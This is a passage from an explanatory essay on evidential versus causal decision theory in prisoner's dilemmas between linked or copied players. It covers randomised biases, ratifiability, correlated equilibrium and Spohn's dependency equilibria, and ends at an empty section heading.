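Without the button, suppose both players have set 0.8 and tossed their coins in private, and one player's coin has come up "cooperate". That player can comply, or it can override the coin and defect. If complying makes it certain that the other player complies with its own coin, complying is worth 3.2. Overriding is worth 8.2 if it is no evidence about the other player, but 1 if it makes it certain that the other will also override, so that both defect whatever their coins show.

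Let s be the probability that the other player also overrides, given that this one does. Overriding is then worth 8.2 − 7.2s, and complying is better when s is above 5/7.2, or about 0.69. If the coin comes up "defect", the player has no reason to override, because complying is worth 8.2 and cooperating is worth at most 4.

If the other player might override even when this one complies, s has to be higher for complying to be the better choice. If t is the probability that the other player overrides when this one complies, complying is worth 3.2(1 − t), and s has to exceed (5 + 3.2t)/7.2. The threshold is 0.78 when t is 0.2, and once t reaches about 0.69 no value of s is high enough. Complying is better only if the other player is sufficiently more likely to override when this one overrides than when it complies.

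Exact copies should be able to keep to their coins. Suppose a player's coin comes up "cooperate" and the player is tempted to defect. If the copy's coin also came up "cooperate", the copy faces the same temptation and will respond in the same way. If the copy's coin came up "defect", it will defect anyway. The player is therefore sure to get 1 if it overrides its coin, while complying is worth 3.2.

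Players who plan to cooperate for certain may also be tempted to change their minds at the last moment. Their threshold is 2/3, only slightly lower than 0.69. Plans with lower biases are harder to keep, because the threshold for a bias of p is (1 + 5p)/(9p), which is 0.78 at p = 0.5. At a bias of 1/4 or less, complying is worth no more than 1, so a player whose coin comes up "cooperate" can't do better by complying, even if overriding the coin makes mutual defection certain.

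A little overriding is enough to wipe out the gain from randomising. Suppose that two players either both follow their coins or both override them, and that they follow them with probability h. A bias of 0.8 is then worth 1 + 3.2h, which is more than the 4 they could get by cooperating without a coin only if h is above 15/16.

### Choosing a policy or choosing an action

Before the toss, an evidential player compares policies, such as "set the coin to 0.8 and do what it shows". After the toss it compares two actions, and it may then reject the policy it preferred earlier. Its payoffs have not changed, but it now knows how the coin landed. If the coin landed on "cooperate", for example, the player is no longer choosing what to do on "defect".

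Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, discuss a version of Newcomb's problem with a similar conflict between earlier and later choices. The experimenters will tell the player whether the money is in the closed box unless the player pays them $1. An evidential player who knew what the box contained would take both boxes in either case, and a reliable predictor would have foreseen this and left the closed box empty. The player therefore pays the dollar to stay ignorant. The player would prefer to commit in advance to taking one box whatever they learned, but they don't have that option.

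In the running example, a button that carries out the coin's result without showing it would serve the same purpose. The button is worth up to 0.2 to an evidential player who would otherwise cooperate for certain. It is worth up to 3.2 to one who would otherwise toss a coin and override the result, and who expects its copy to do the same.

Under some decision theories, the player should follow the policy even without a button. Isaacs and Levinstein describe cohesive decision theory as, roughly, following the plan you would have committed to at the start of your life. A player who follows this rule would comply with its coin. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, also argues for making decisions "updatelessly", which means following the policy that looked best before you learned your own circumstances. According to the FAQ *Evidential Cooperation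 in Large Worlds*, updatelessness arguably makes many interactions more symmetrical, which helps evidential players cooperate. The coins are an example, because the players are sure to face the same decision before the toss but not after it.

Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, rejects this kind of argument. He discusses a case in which a driver will rescue a traveller only if the driver predicts that the traveller will pay him later from a cash machine. The traveller has an incentive to commit to paying beforehand, but once at the machine would be better off not paying. DiGiovanni doesn't see why rationality should require choices made at different times to be consistent. On his view, a player may wish before the coin toss that it could bind itself, but that wish gives it no reason to comply with the result afterwards. For that, it needs either a real commitment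 or evidence that the two players' responses to their coins are linked.

Isaacs and Levinstein think another case is a stronger objection to EDT. Kidnappers toss a fair coin to decide whether to free John or torture him. In each of two rounds John sees a light, which is red with probability 0.9 if he is to be tortured and 0.1 if he is to be freed, and is otherwise green. When he sees red he may pay $1 to ensure that any later light will be red too. The kidnappers erase his memory between rounds, and he knows that he always makes the same choice on seeing red. If he sees red and doesn't pay, his probability of torture is 0.9. If he pays, he might already have rigged the light he is looking at, so his probability of torture is between 0.5 and 0.9. EDT therefore tells him to pay, because paying is evidence that he is less likely to be tortured, although it can't affect whether he is.

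Their argument depends on how John should reason when he doesn't know which round he is in. They concede that the argument fails if seeing red now tells him only that he sees red at least once.

Even if the argument is sound, it doesn't directly apply to setting a bias. Half of all people in John's position are tortured whether or not they pay, and those who pay also lose their money. By contrast, linked players who both set 0.8 average 4.2 each, while pairs who defect get 1. A causal theorist will still object that no player caused its copy's bias by setting its own, but the evidential player can point to a better average result.

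### How strong the link is likely to be

All of these calculations use the player's own conditional credences, such as r and s. The FAQ quotes the philosopher Arif Ahmed's point that EDT uses credences of this kind, not population frequencies. It gives the example of a condition that causes both lung cancer and a tendency to smoke. Smokers get cancer more often than others, but someone who has noticed a craving to smoke may already have all the evidence about the condition that lighting a cigarette could provide. Similarly, people who resemble each other may often make the same choice, but a player who already knows how it is inclined to choose may learn little more about the others by choosing.

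Such credences are also hard to check. A player learns at most what happened at the bias it set, not what the other player would have done at a different one. Suppose Alice thinks Bob would not match a bias of 0.8, so she sets 0. If she is wrong, she will not find out. Two players could agree about everything that either can verify and still disagree about how closely they are linked. In a series of games they could try biases that look unpromising, but they would give up some expected payoff each time and might disrupt cooperation that was working.

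When players disagree about the link between their choices, the disagreement can itself break that link. If Alice and Bob both think that unlinked players never cooperate, but Alice puts r at 0.9 and Bob puts it at 0.1, Alice will cooperate with probability 0.79 and Bob with probability 0. Her expected payoff is then about 0.2 and his is about 8.1.

Buhler's conditions for a link take account of this. Two players must have compatible decision theories, have seen compatible evidence, and process information similarly enough to reach the same beliefs about whether they are linked. In *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, a 2023 piece that may no longer reflect his views, Buhler argues that people underestimate how demanding these conditions are. If you tell someone the same fact on two days, in different ways and when they are in different moods, they may draw different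 conclusions. He thinks even a slightly different past or future version of himself might not be linked to him.

One can reply that what a player should do depends on its beliefs, not on how it acquired them. If two players have the same beliefs, including the belief that they reason alike, each has grounds to cooperate even if they formed those beliefs in different ways. This is a good reply to the claim that the players must share a history. But a belief in a link can be false. A player who wrongly believes it is linked to someone who always cooperates will cooperate and get 4, when it could have got 10 by defecting. The player's r determines the value of a bias, but how well the player actually does depends on whether r is accurate.

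Much of the debate about these links concerns evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), the cooperation between distant agents that Treutlein models. Helping agents whose values differ from yours may be evidence that some of them are helping you. Oesterheld maintains that our decisions about whether to cooperate correlate with those of agents whose values differ from ours. He notes that if they didn't, we would have no need to cooperate with those agents, except to coordinate.

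In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) doubts that the idea can guide action, at least for humans and early AIs. He sketches a model of decision-making in which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. Buhler, who says DiGiovanni makes the same case better, notes that two animals that look and behave exactly alike probably have a common origin, since evolution rarely produces such close likeness twice. He argues that agents whose decisions are linked have likewise probably been shaped by similar influences, which would tend to give them similar values. Agents linked to you who have different values would be very hard to identify, so you would not know whom to help or how.

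The evidential argument makes a distinctive difference only when linked players want different things. The running example shows why it would add so little if they shared values. Suppose both players care only about their total payoff, which is 8 if both cooperate, 10 if one does and 2 if neither does. If the other player cooperates with probability q, cooperating is worth 10 − 2q and defecting is worth 2 + 8q. These are equal at q = 0.8. If each player cooperated with that probability, neither would have a reason to change, even if neither took its own choice as evidence of anything. They would be trying to avoid both doing the same thing, which is the kind of coordination that Oesterheld makes an exception for.

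Oesterheld's donation game suggests that such links can favour cooperation among many players even if, as some people think, the links are weak. Each of twenty players can either add $2 to every other player's payoff or add $5 to its own. If a player's cooperation raises the probability that each of the nineteen others cooperates by d, the player expects to gain $38d from cooperating while giving up $5. An evidential player should cooperate if d is above about 13 percentage points. With a thousand players, the threshold falls to about a quarter of one percentage point.

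The FAQ makes the same point about a large universe. Even if your chance of being linked to any one agent is small, you can be confident of being linked to many if the links are somewhat independent. If you instead had a small chance of being linked to everyone and were otherwise linked to nobody, the expected gain in the donation game would be the same, but it would depend on an unlikely outcome.

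This reply works only if a single sacrifice can bring help from many others. Buhler describes someone who practises ECL as playing a separate one-shot prisoner's dilemma against every other agent. If each game requires its own sacrifice, weak links don't add up, because r has to be high enough in each game by itself. It is also uncertain whether distant agents can find a single action that counts as cooperating with all of them. The FAQ acknowledges that agents with different options may not agree on what cooperation is, and suggests that they could all commit to benefiting the combined values of the agents they cooperate with. Players in a prisoner's dilemma have a much easier task, since they have the same two options and can work out the same best bias from the same payoffs.

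Players in the donation game also have no reason to randomise. The payoffs are additive, so if all twenty biases are linked, each player expects 5 + 33p dollars, which is highest at p = 1. Many weak links can therefore justify cooperating with certainty in that game. In the two-player running example, the player has only one link, so that link must be strong enough by itself.

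## Valuing a randomised choice by what it causes

Under causal decision theory (CDT), even a perfect link between the players gives no reason to cooperate. CDT holds the other player's probability of cooperating, q, fixed while the player varies its own bias, p. As in the standard calculation, the value of the bias then falls linearly, by 1 + 5q between p = 0 and p = 1, so the best bias is 0 whatever q is.

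Harper (1986), in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, separates chances from credences to justify holding q fixed even when the player is certain that its copy sets the same bias. Each bias that the other player might have set corresponds to a hypothesis about that player's chance of cooperating. Since neither player can influence the other, the first player's choice doesn't change this chance, though it may change how likely the first player thinks each hypothesis is.

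Suppose a player facing its copy has provisionally decided to cooperate with probability 0.8. It is now sure that its copy has chosen 0.8 too, so keeping to 0.8 is worth 4.2, but switching to certain defection is worth 8.2, the same as against a stranger who cooperates with probability 0.8. The table gives the same comparison for other provisional decisions.

| Provisional bias | Value of keeping it | Value of switching to certain defection |
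|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 4.2 | 8.2 |
| 0.5 | 3.75 | 5.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

An evidential player compares the values in the middle column and chooses 0.8. A causal player compares the two values in each row and would rather switch unless it has already settled on 0. Knowing that the other player is a copy changes q, and therefore how much the player would gain by switching, but defection still has the higher value.

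### Choices that undermine themselves

The comparison in each row tests what Richard Jeffrey, who developed evidential decision theory (EDT), called ratifiability. A choice is ratifiable if no alternative has a higher expected utility, assuming one has made that choice. Harper interprets the test causally. The player updates its beliefs about the other player assuming it has made a given choice, then holds those beliefs fixed while it compares the alternatives. Harper proposes that a player choose the ratifiable option with the highest causal expected utility.

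In the prisoner's dilemma, certain defection is the only ratifiable bias. In some other problems, such as Death in Damascus, no definite action is ratifiable. A man must decide whether to stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, who is very good at predicting people, has already decided where to look for him. If the man decides to stay, he has reason to think that Death will be in Damascus, so Aleppo looks better. If he decides to flee, Damascus looks better.

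The man can stop this by tossing a fair coin. If meeting Death is worth −100 and escaping is worth 0, the coin guarantees him an expected −50 wherever Death goes. With a biased coin, Death would be more likely to find him in one place than the other. Harper assumes that Death can predict which coin the man will use but not how it will land. Without that assumption, the man would have reason to reconsider as soon as he saw the result.

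Harper also describes a shell game, invented by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, in which a very good predictor has put money under three shells based on which one he expects you to pick.

| Predicted choice | Under shell 1 | Under shell 2 | Under shell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell 1 | 10 cents | Nothing | Nothing |
| Shell 2 | Nothing | $10 | $100 |
| Shell 3 | Nothing | $200 | $20 |

If the player can't randomise, the only ratifiable choice is shell 1, which pays 10 cents. A player who settles on shell 2 expects more from shell 3, and vice versa. But a player who picks shell 2 with probability 2/3 and shell 3 with probability 1/3 can expect about $73 from either, and so has no reason to switch. Harper's requirement that choices be ratifiable looks absurd if it forces the player to take 10 cents, but much more reasonable when the player can randomise.

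This defence depends on how the predictor treats randomisers. The $73 figure rests on the assumption that he prepares for shell 2 two thirds of the time and for shell 3 one third of the time. If he left every shell empty for anyone he expected to randomise, as Newcomb's predictor does with the closed box, the mixture would be worth nothing. Harper acknowledges that the player's beliefs given a mixture needn't be the corresponding average of its beliefs given each definite choice.

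Harper doesn't think the player always needs a physical coin. The man in Damascus may waver until he is equally inclined to stay and to go, and leaning further either way will push him back. If something then forces him to choose, his indecision acts as the coin. This would be dangerous for exact copies, because their indecision might resolve the same way.

### Chicken

The game of Chicken shows what this kind of mixing can and can't achieve. Swerving counts as cooperating, and the payoffs are the same as before: each driver gets 0 if both swerve and −10 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1.

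If the other driver swerves with probability q, swerving is worth q − 1 and going straight is worth q − 10(1 − q), or 11q − 10. A bias of p towards swerving is therefore worth

11q − 10 + p(9 − 10q).

This is still a straight line in p, but it now slopes upwards if q is below 0.9 and downwards if q is above 0.9. A driver who faces a copy would rather swerve more often after settling on a bias below 0.9, and less often after settling on a bias above it. The only ratifiable bias is 0.9, which gives each driver an expected payoff of −0.1.

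Linked drivers with private coins can do slightly better. If both set p, each expects −10(1 − p)², which reaches its maximum of 0 at p = 1. The causal driver won't commit to swerving because going straight would bring 1 instead of 0 if the copy were sure to swerve. Both copies reason this way, so both accept a 1 per cent chance of a crash.

If the copies' devices always gave the same result, a bias of 0.9 would be much worse. Both drivers would go straight one time in ten, so each would have an expected payoff of −1. A causal driver would still value the bias at −0.1, because it holds the other's probability of swerving at 0.9 whatever its own device's result. Its causal expected utility would therefore differ from the payoff it should expect on average.

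Causal players who mix sometimes do at least as well as linked evidential ones. Harper discusses a game that Reed Richter devised as an objection to causal theory. You and a partner each choose a safe or a risky option, and you expect your partner to choose as you do. You each get 10 if both choose the safe option, 100 if your choices differ and −1,000 if both choose the risky one. Richter held that you should choose the safe option, although it isn't ratifiable, because the risky option would bring you 100 if your partner is playing safe. Harper replies that you should choose the safe option with probability 0.9244. This is ratifiable and has an expected value of 16.8 if your partner does the same, compared with 10 if you both play safe.

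In Richter's game, an evidential player with a private coin would choose the same bias as a causal player. When linked players both raise their biases, each player's payoff changes partly because its own bias has risen and partly because the other's has. The causal player counts only the first effect, while the evidential player counts both. The players in Richter's game always receive equal payoffs, so the two effects are equal and are zero at the same bias. In the running example, the effect of the player's own bias is −(1 + 5p) and the effect of the other's is 9 − 5p. Their sum is zero at 0.8, but the first is negative at every bias.

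| Game | Ratifiable bias against a copy | Payoff | Best bias for linked players with private coins | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 4.2 |
| Chicken | 0.9 | −0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Richter's game | 0.924 | 16.8 | 0.924 | 16.8 |

### Correlated equilibrium

Causal players can also benefit from correlating their actions if they have a suitable signal. In Chicken, a public coin toss could decide which driver swerves. The driver chosen to swerve would rather lose 1 than crash, and the other would rather win 1 than get 0 by swerving too. Both would therefore follow the result, and each would have an expected payoff of 0 before the toss, the same as linked drivers who always swerve.

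Aumann generalised this idea as correlated equilibrium. A chance device selects a combination of actions from a known joint distribution and tells each player only its own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying, given that the others obey. For two players, this means that whenever the device recommends a,

Σ P(b | a) × [u(a, b) − u(a′, b)] ≥ 0

for every alternative a′, with the sum running over the other player's actions b.

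In Aumann's version of Chicken, each driver gets 6 if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. Suppose the device selects each of the three crash-free outcomes with probability 1/3. A driver told to go straight knows that the other has been told to swerve, and obeys because going straight gives 7 and swerving gives 6. A driver told to swerve thinks the other is equally likely to swerve or go straight, so obeying has an expected payoff of 4 and disobeying 3.5. Each driver's expected payoff before the device selects an outcome is 5, compared with 4.67 in the mixed Nash equilibrium, where the drivers randomise independently.

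Spohn shows that in the best correlated equilibrium that treats the drivers alike, both swerve together half the time and each expects 5.25. If they swerved together more often, a driver told to swerve would be so confident that the other was swerving that he would go straight instead. Linked drivers can get 6 each by always swerving.

In the prisoner's dilemma, no signal is enough to make the players cooperate. Suppose the device tells a player to cooperate, and let c be the probability that it has told the other player the same. In the running example, obeying is worth 4c and disobeying is worth 1 + 9c. Disobeying is better for every c, including c = 1, when the two players always receive the same instruction. Mutual defection is therefore the only correlated equilibrium.

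Aumann's condition uses the same probability, P(b | a), to value both the recommended action a and the alternative a′, because disobeying doesn't change what the other player has been told. An evidential player who took their own disobedience as evidence that the other player would disobey would value a′ with P(b | a′) instead. Correlated instructions make the other player's action predictable, but they don't by themselves make it depend on whether the first player obeys.

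Aumann's result doesn't require a real device. If the players start from the same prior beliefs, and it is common knowledge that each maximises its expected payoff given what it knows, their actions will form a correlated equilibrium. For example, someone who knows that two people went to the same business school, but not what it teaches, may expect them to act alike without being able to guess how. Aumann's theory allows for this kind of correlation, which resembles Hofstadter's common cause, but it still leads to defection in a prisoner's dilemma. The players would defect even without common priors, since defection is better whatever a player believes about the other.

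### Who ends up richer

In the running example, two copies who follow causal theory get 1 each, while two who follow evidential theory can get 4 each, or 4.2 if they use private coins. Critics of causal theory ask its defenders, "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" The complaint is more familiar from Newcomb's problem. With a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time, people who take one box average $990,000 and people who take both average $11,000, according to Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*.

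Causal theorists reply that the people who took both boxes never had a chance to get the million. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* compares this to a choice between two buttons, marked "dark" and "blonde". People who press the button that matches their hair get a million if they are blonde and a thousand if they are dark. Nearly everyone who presses "blonde" becomes a millionaire, but that doesn't mean dark-haired people should have pressed it. Likewise, a player whose copy has defected could only have got 1 or 0, and a player who got 4 could have had 10.

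An evidential theorist can answer that hair colour is a poor comparison because it doesn't result from reasoning, whereas the copy defects because of the same reasoning that the player is now going through. The causal theorist can accept this and still insist that the player has no more control over the copy's reasoning than over its hair colour.

Another causal argument, which the chapter traces to Nozick, appeals to a better-informed friend. A friend who has seen what is in the boxes will advise you to take both whether or not the million is there, so you can follow her advice without hearing it. Similarly, a friend who has seen the copy's choice will always tell you to defect.

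This is a strong argument in a prisoner's dilemma, but it doesn't carry over to Chicken. There, the friend's advice depends on what the other driver will do. She says "go straight" if the other will swerve, and "swerve" if the other will go straight. So a causal driver who sets 0.9 can't claim to be following advice it would get whatever the other driver does. Even in the prisoner's dilemma, the friend is advising one player with the other's choice fixed. If both copies have such a friend and follow her advice, they get 1 each.

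Evidential reasoners can also earn more against opponents who are nothing like them. Harper gives a game in which your first option pays 3 or 0 and your second pays 10 or 2, depending on what the opponent does. You are sure the opponent will make the best response to whatever you choose, so you would get 3 from the first option and 2 from the second. EDT recommends the first and CDT the second. Harper considers the evidential answer wrong, because your choice can't influence the opponent's and the second option pays more against either response.

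The same belief about the opponent would make an evidential player defect in a prisoner's dilemma, since the best response to either action is to defect. The two theories come apart there only if the player expects the other to match its choice, not to exploit it. (Harper's example has payoffs of 3, 0, 10 and 2, which also violate the RCA condition, so linked players with private coins would do best at a bias of 0.6.)

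Lewis, who defended taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, called the argument over riches "a standoff". He thought his side could consistently maintain that the predictor had "richly pre-rewarded" the other side, and that the other side could consistently disagree. The two sides make different comparisons. A defector always earns more than a cooperator when the opponent's bias is held fixed, but cooperators earn more when each player meets its own copy. The winnings alone can't settle which comparison a rational player should make.

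### Attempts to bring the theories together

Some philosophers have tried to remove the conflict by showing that evidential players would also defect. Ellery Eells and Jeffrey suggested that by the end of its deliberation, a player knows the beliefs and desires on which it is about to act. If the link between the players works only through those beliefs and desires, knowing them screens off the action, which then provides no further evidence about the other player. An evidential player would then hold q fixed too, and defect.

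Skyrms showed that this argument doesn't reliably make the theories agree, even granting its assumptions about how people deliberate. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, changes one of those assumptions and gets much wider agreement. He models deliberation as a feedback loop in which a player's inclination to act is evidence about the world, that evidence changes the expected utilities of its options, and the new utilities change its inclination. In his models, the theories still conflict only when the player expects not to be fully effective as an agent. If he is right, a player that thinks its problem through and can carry out its decision has less reason to treat its final choice as evidence than the simple calculation against a copy suggests.

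Price proposes a compromise that changes our idea of causation instead. Under his proposal, part of what causation means is that beliefs about causes constrain the conditional probabilities EDT uses. In the most supernatural versions of Newcomb's problem, he would say that causation works strangely and take one box. In more realistic versions, he would side with the causal theorists. A copy of the player is hard to classify because it may match the player as reliably as a supernatural predictor, but for the ordinary reason that they share a design.

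### Spohn's causal case for cooperation

Spohn wants to keep the usual view of causation and still justify taking one box. He had defended taking both since 1976, but critics complained that people who do so end up poorer, and he came to find the usual reply self-pitying. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), he argues that causal theorists' models leave out the agent's own decision, which comes before the action and may have other effects.

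Spohn begins with the toxin puzzle. A scientist will pay you $10,000 if a brain scanner finds that, by midnight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make you feel awful for a few hours, and you keep the money whether or not you drink it. If you make up your mind at noon, you have no reason to drink, and if you foresee this, it's hard to see how you can form the intention. On Spohn's view, the decision you make before midnight causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking. He concludes that you should decide to drink, since $10,000 is worth a few hours of sickness, and he counts refusing to reconsider as part of being decided.

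Spohn treats Newcomb's problem the same way. If your decision to take one box influenced the prediction, it was a common cause of the prediction and the action, and a causal theorist should endorse that decision. This doesn't commit him to treating all evidence about causes as a reason to act. If a gene caused both lung cancer and the desire to smoke, and smoking were harmless, he would tell someone with the desire to go ahead and smoke. If the desire itself caused the cancer, it would be better not to have the desire, and so not to smoke.

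The predictor acts before you have heard about the boxes, so Spohn has to say that you were committed to taking one box all along and discover this by deliberating. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account, but points out that people have many beliefs they have never considered, such as that there are no polar bears in Africa. *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox* replies to Spohn by reaching the same choice through a different kind of causal model, which adds non-causal knowledge to the usual network of causes.

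Spohn's argument gives a causal reason to randomise when applied to a player who decides before its copy exists. Suppose a program fixes its bias today, and tomorrow someone duplicates it and gives each duplicate an independent coin. Today's decision causes both duplicates' biases, so choosing bias p has a causal value of 1 + 8p − 5p², which is highest at p = 0.8. However, the duplicates must keep to that decision, because one that reconsidered using causal decision theory would take the other's bias of 0.8 as fixed and defect.

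If the copy already exists, neither player's decision causes the other's, so something earlier, such as their shared design, must have caused both. This is closer to the causal structure that Eells gave for Newcomb's problem, and Spohn agrees that taking both boxes is rational under that structure. In *Dependency Equilibria*, Spohn suggests that the players' decision situations are jointly caused and entangled, and that each player is free to maintain the entanglement and cooperate or to break it and defect. He presents this only as the outline of a defence. It still needs an account of how one player's decision to maintain the entanglement makes any difference to what the other does.

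He thinks his approach improves on the mirror principle, which mutual defection satisfies as well as mutual cooperation does. Explaining why the players would cooperate also requires a theory of rationality. His theory replaces correlated equilibrium with dependency equilibrium, in which players compare their actions by conditional expected utility.

Causal players can avoid these difficulties if they can make binding commitments. Spohn describes a scheme by John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten in which Ann commits to cooperating if Bob does, Bob then commits to cooperating, and an outside mechanism penalises anyone who breaks their word. In the running example, the penalty would have to exceed 6, the amount a player gains by defecting against a cooperator. The players could instead commit to a public coin, which gives each an expected payoff of 5. Any penalty above 1 would then be enough, because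 the player told to cooperate gets 0 by complying and 1 by defecting.

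## Checking that the choices are stable together

An evidential player facing its copy sets a bias of 0.8 because it expects the copy to set 0.8 too. The copy has expectations about the player as well, and one can ask whether each could hold its expectations and still do what the other expects. Game theorists usually check this with Nash equilibrium, which assumes that the players act independently. Spohn's dependency equilibrium makes the same check for players whose choices are evidence about each other. (Evidential equilibrium and co-action equilibrium have a similar purpose.)

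### The definition

The definition starts from a joint distribution over the players' actions, which both players accept. Each player can use it to work out P(b | a), the probability that the other does b given that it does a itself, and so the evidential value V(a) of each of its own actions. The distribution is a dependency equilibrium if, for each player, every action with positive probability has the highest V available to that player. If a player might take either of two actions, both must therefore have the same V.

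The table applies this test to four distributions in which each player cooperates with probability 0.8. The first three are the ones compared earlier.

| How the two results are related | Both cooperate | Only one cooperates | Both defect | V(cooperate) | V(defect) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 4 | 1 |
| Independent | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 3.2 | 8.2 |
| Never both "defect" | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 3 | 10 |
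| Partly correlated | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 3.7 | 3.7 |

Only the last distribution passes. Players who always match get 4 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so they have no reason to defect a fifth of the time. Players with independent coins would rather defect whenever their coins tell them to cooperate, and so would players who follow the public die. The partly correlated players have no such regrets, but they get only 3.7 on average, compared with 4.2 from independent coins and 4.4 from the die. (None of the four is a correlated equilibrium.)

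### Actions that nobody takes

Spohn noticed a flaw in this definition. If both players are certain to cooperate, defecting has probability zero, and calculating P(b | defect) means dividing by zero. The distribution then doesn't determine a defector's expected payoff, so there is nothing to compare with the 4 that a cooperator gets.

He repairs the definition by using a sequence of distributions that converges to the original one, each giving every combination of actions a positive probability. All the conditional probabilities are then defined at every step, and the test compares the limits of V(cooperate) and V(defect).

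Suppose each player intends to cooperate but defects by mistake with a small probability, which shrinks towards zero along the sequence. If the two players' mistakes are independent, a player who defects can still be nearly sure that the other cooperates, so V(defect) approaches 10 and mutual cooperation fails the test. If the mistakes nearly always coincide, V(defect) approaches 1 and mutual cooperation passes. The definition requires only that at least one sequence passes the test, so mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium.

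One can restate this as a condition on the players' beliefs. Let c be the probability, in the limit, that the other player cooperates given that this one defects. Defecting is then worth 1 + 9c, which is no more than 4 as long as c is at most 1/3. Similarly, for mutual defection, cooperating is worth four times the probability that the other player cooperates too, so that probability must be at most 1/4.

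Two exact copies who are certain to match satisfy the condition for mutual cooperation but not the one for mutual defection. Mutual defection is still a dependency equilibrium of the game, because other beliefs would support it and the definition doesn't require the players to actually hold those beliefs.

*Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025) mentions a slightly stricter definition for distributions that give some actions zero probability. Under that definition, some Nash equilibria aren't dependency equilibria.

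### Which outcomes qualify

Treutlein extends dependency equilibria to games in which players are unsure of each other's values and circumstances, and proves several results, including that every Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. Players in a Nash equilibrium act independently, so their conditional and ordinary expected utilities are equal, and by definition no alternative action gives a player higher expected utility.

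His printed proof uses the same distribution at every step of the sequence. This works only if the distribution gives every action a positive probability, which mutual defection doesn't. Adding small independent mistakes fixes this by giving every action a positive probability. A player who cooperates by mistake then still expects the other to defect, so cooperating is worth almost nothing while defecting is worth about 1.

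Treutlein also shows that an outcome in which every player takes a definite action is a dependency equilibrium if it is at least as good for everyone as some Nash equilibrium. Spohn had proved this for two players. Both proofs assign each player the belief that, if they depart from the outcome, the others will play the Nash equilibrium. In the running example, a player who cooperates gets 4, while one who defects expects to meet a defector and get 1. In Chicken, drivers who both swerve get 0 each, which is better than the −0.1 they get in the mixed Nash equilibrium. Swerving together is therefore also a dependency equilibrium, although drivers who reason causally wouldn't keep to it.

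Treutlein compares this result to the folk theorems for repeated games, in which players can sustain many outcomes by punishing anyone who departs from them. Players can't punish each other in a single round, so a player instead takes its own departure as a sign that the others have departed too.

The theorem applies only to definite actions. Independent coins with a bias of 0.8 are better for both players than mutual defection, and so is a public coin that decides which of them defects, but neither arrangement is a dependency equilibrium over the two actions. Lone cooperation is not stable either, whatever the cooperator believes about the other player, because a lone cooperator gets 0 and defecting always brings at least 1.

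In one of Treutlein's examples, having too few players rules out cooperation. Each player is equally likely to be of either of two types, and players of the same type always act alike. The cooperative action is worth 2 to every player, including the one who takes it. The selfish action is worth 3 to every player of the same type as the one who takes it, and nothing to the rest. With only one other player, acting selfishly is worth at least 3 + 3/2 = 4.5, while universal cooperation is worth only 4. With ten others, universal cooperation is worth 22 and universal selfishness 18, so cooperation can be a dependency equilibrium.

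If the players' actions are independent in every distribution along the sequence, then the dependency equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. Independence in the final distribution alone is not enough. For example, when both players are certain to cooperate, their actions count as independent, since neither player has anything left to learn about the other. Mutual cooperation is still a dependency equilibrium because the players' mistakes can be correlated in the earlier distributions.

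*Geometry of Dependency Equilibria* (2022) finds the same connection by treating dependency equilibria as solutions of polynomial equations. If every action has positive probability, the solutions in which the players act independently are exactly the Nash equilibria.

### An equilibrium for every rate of cooperation

To find the symmetric equilibria of the running example, suppose that each player cooperates with overall probability p. Let y be the probability that the row player cooperates and the column player defects, and let the opposite split have the same probability. Both players then cooperate with probability p − y and both defect with probability 1 − p − y, so

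V(cooperate) = 4(p − y)/p = 4 − 4y/p

V(defect) = (10y + 1 − p − y)/(1 − p) = 1 + 9y/(1 − p).

These are equal when y = 3p(1 − p)/(4 + 5p), and both actions are then worth

4(1 + 8p)/(4 + 5p).

With this value of y, the other outcomes always have positive probability, so there is a symmetric dependency equilibrium for every p between 0 and 1. Mutual defection and mutual cooperation are the endpoints of this range and require taking the limit.

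| Overall cooperation rate (p) | Chance of meeting a cooperator if one cooperates | Chance of meeting a cooperator if one defects | Payoff from either action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.12 | 2.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 3.08 |
| 0.8 | 0.925 | 0.30 | 3.70 |
| 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.33 | 3.93 |

The difference between the two chances of meeting a cooperator is (1 + 5p)/(4 + 5p). This is the threshold that Buhler's formula gave for a partly linked player, if unlinked players cooperate at the same rate p. A player is willing to take either action only at this threshold. An equilibrium in which both players cooperate half the time therefore requires a correlation of exactly 7/13, or about 0.54. If the players were independent, the difference would be zero and p would have to be −1/5, the impossible probability from the standard calculation.

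Some equilibria give the players different expected payoffs, both in the running example and in Spohn's own prisoner's dilemma. Suppose Alice and Bob both cooperate with probability 0.1, only Alice cooperates with probability 0.3, and both defect with probability 0.6. Bob then cooperates a quarter of the time if Alice cooperates and never if she defects, so she expects 1 from either action. Alice always cooperates if Bob does, and a third of the time if he defects, so he expects 4 from either action. Neither has a reason to switch actions, so this is an equilibrium even though Bob expects four times as much as Alice.

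No dependency equilibrium over the two actions gives either player more than 4. If a player might cooperate, its expected payoff from cooperating is four times the probability that the other does too, which is at most 4. Any other action it might take must have the same expected payoff. If one player never cooperates, the other would get 0 by cooperating, so it never cooperates either and both get 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore at least as good for both players as any other dependency equilibrium. Spohn found the same in his version of the game, and he considers the equilibria that no other improves on to be the most interesting.

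### Treating biases as the actions

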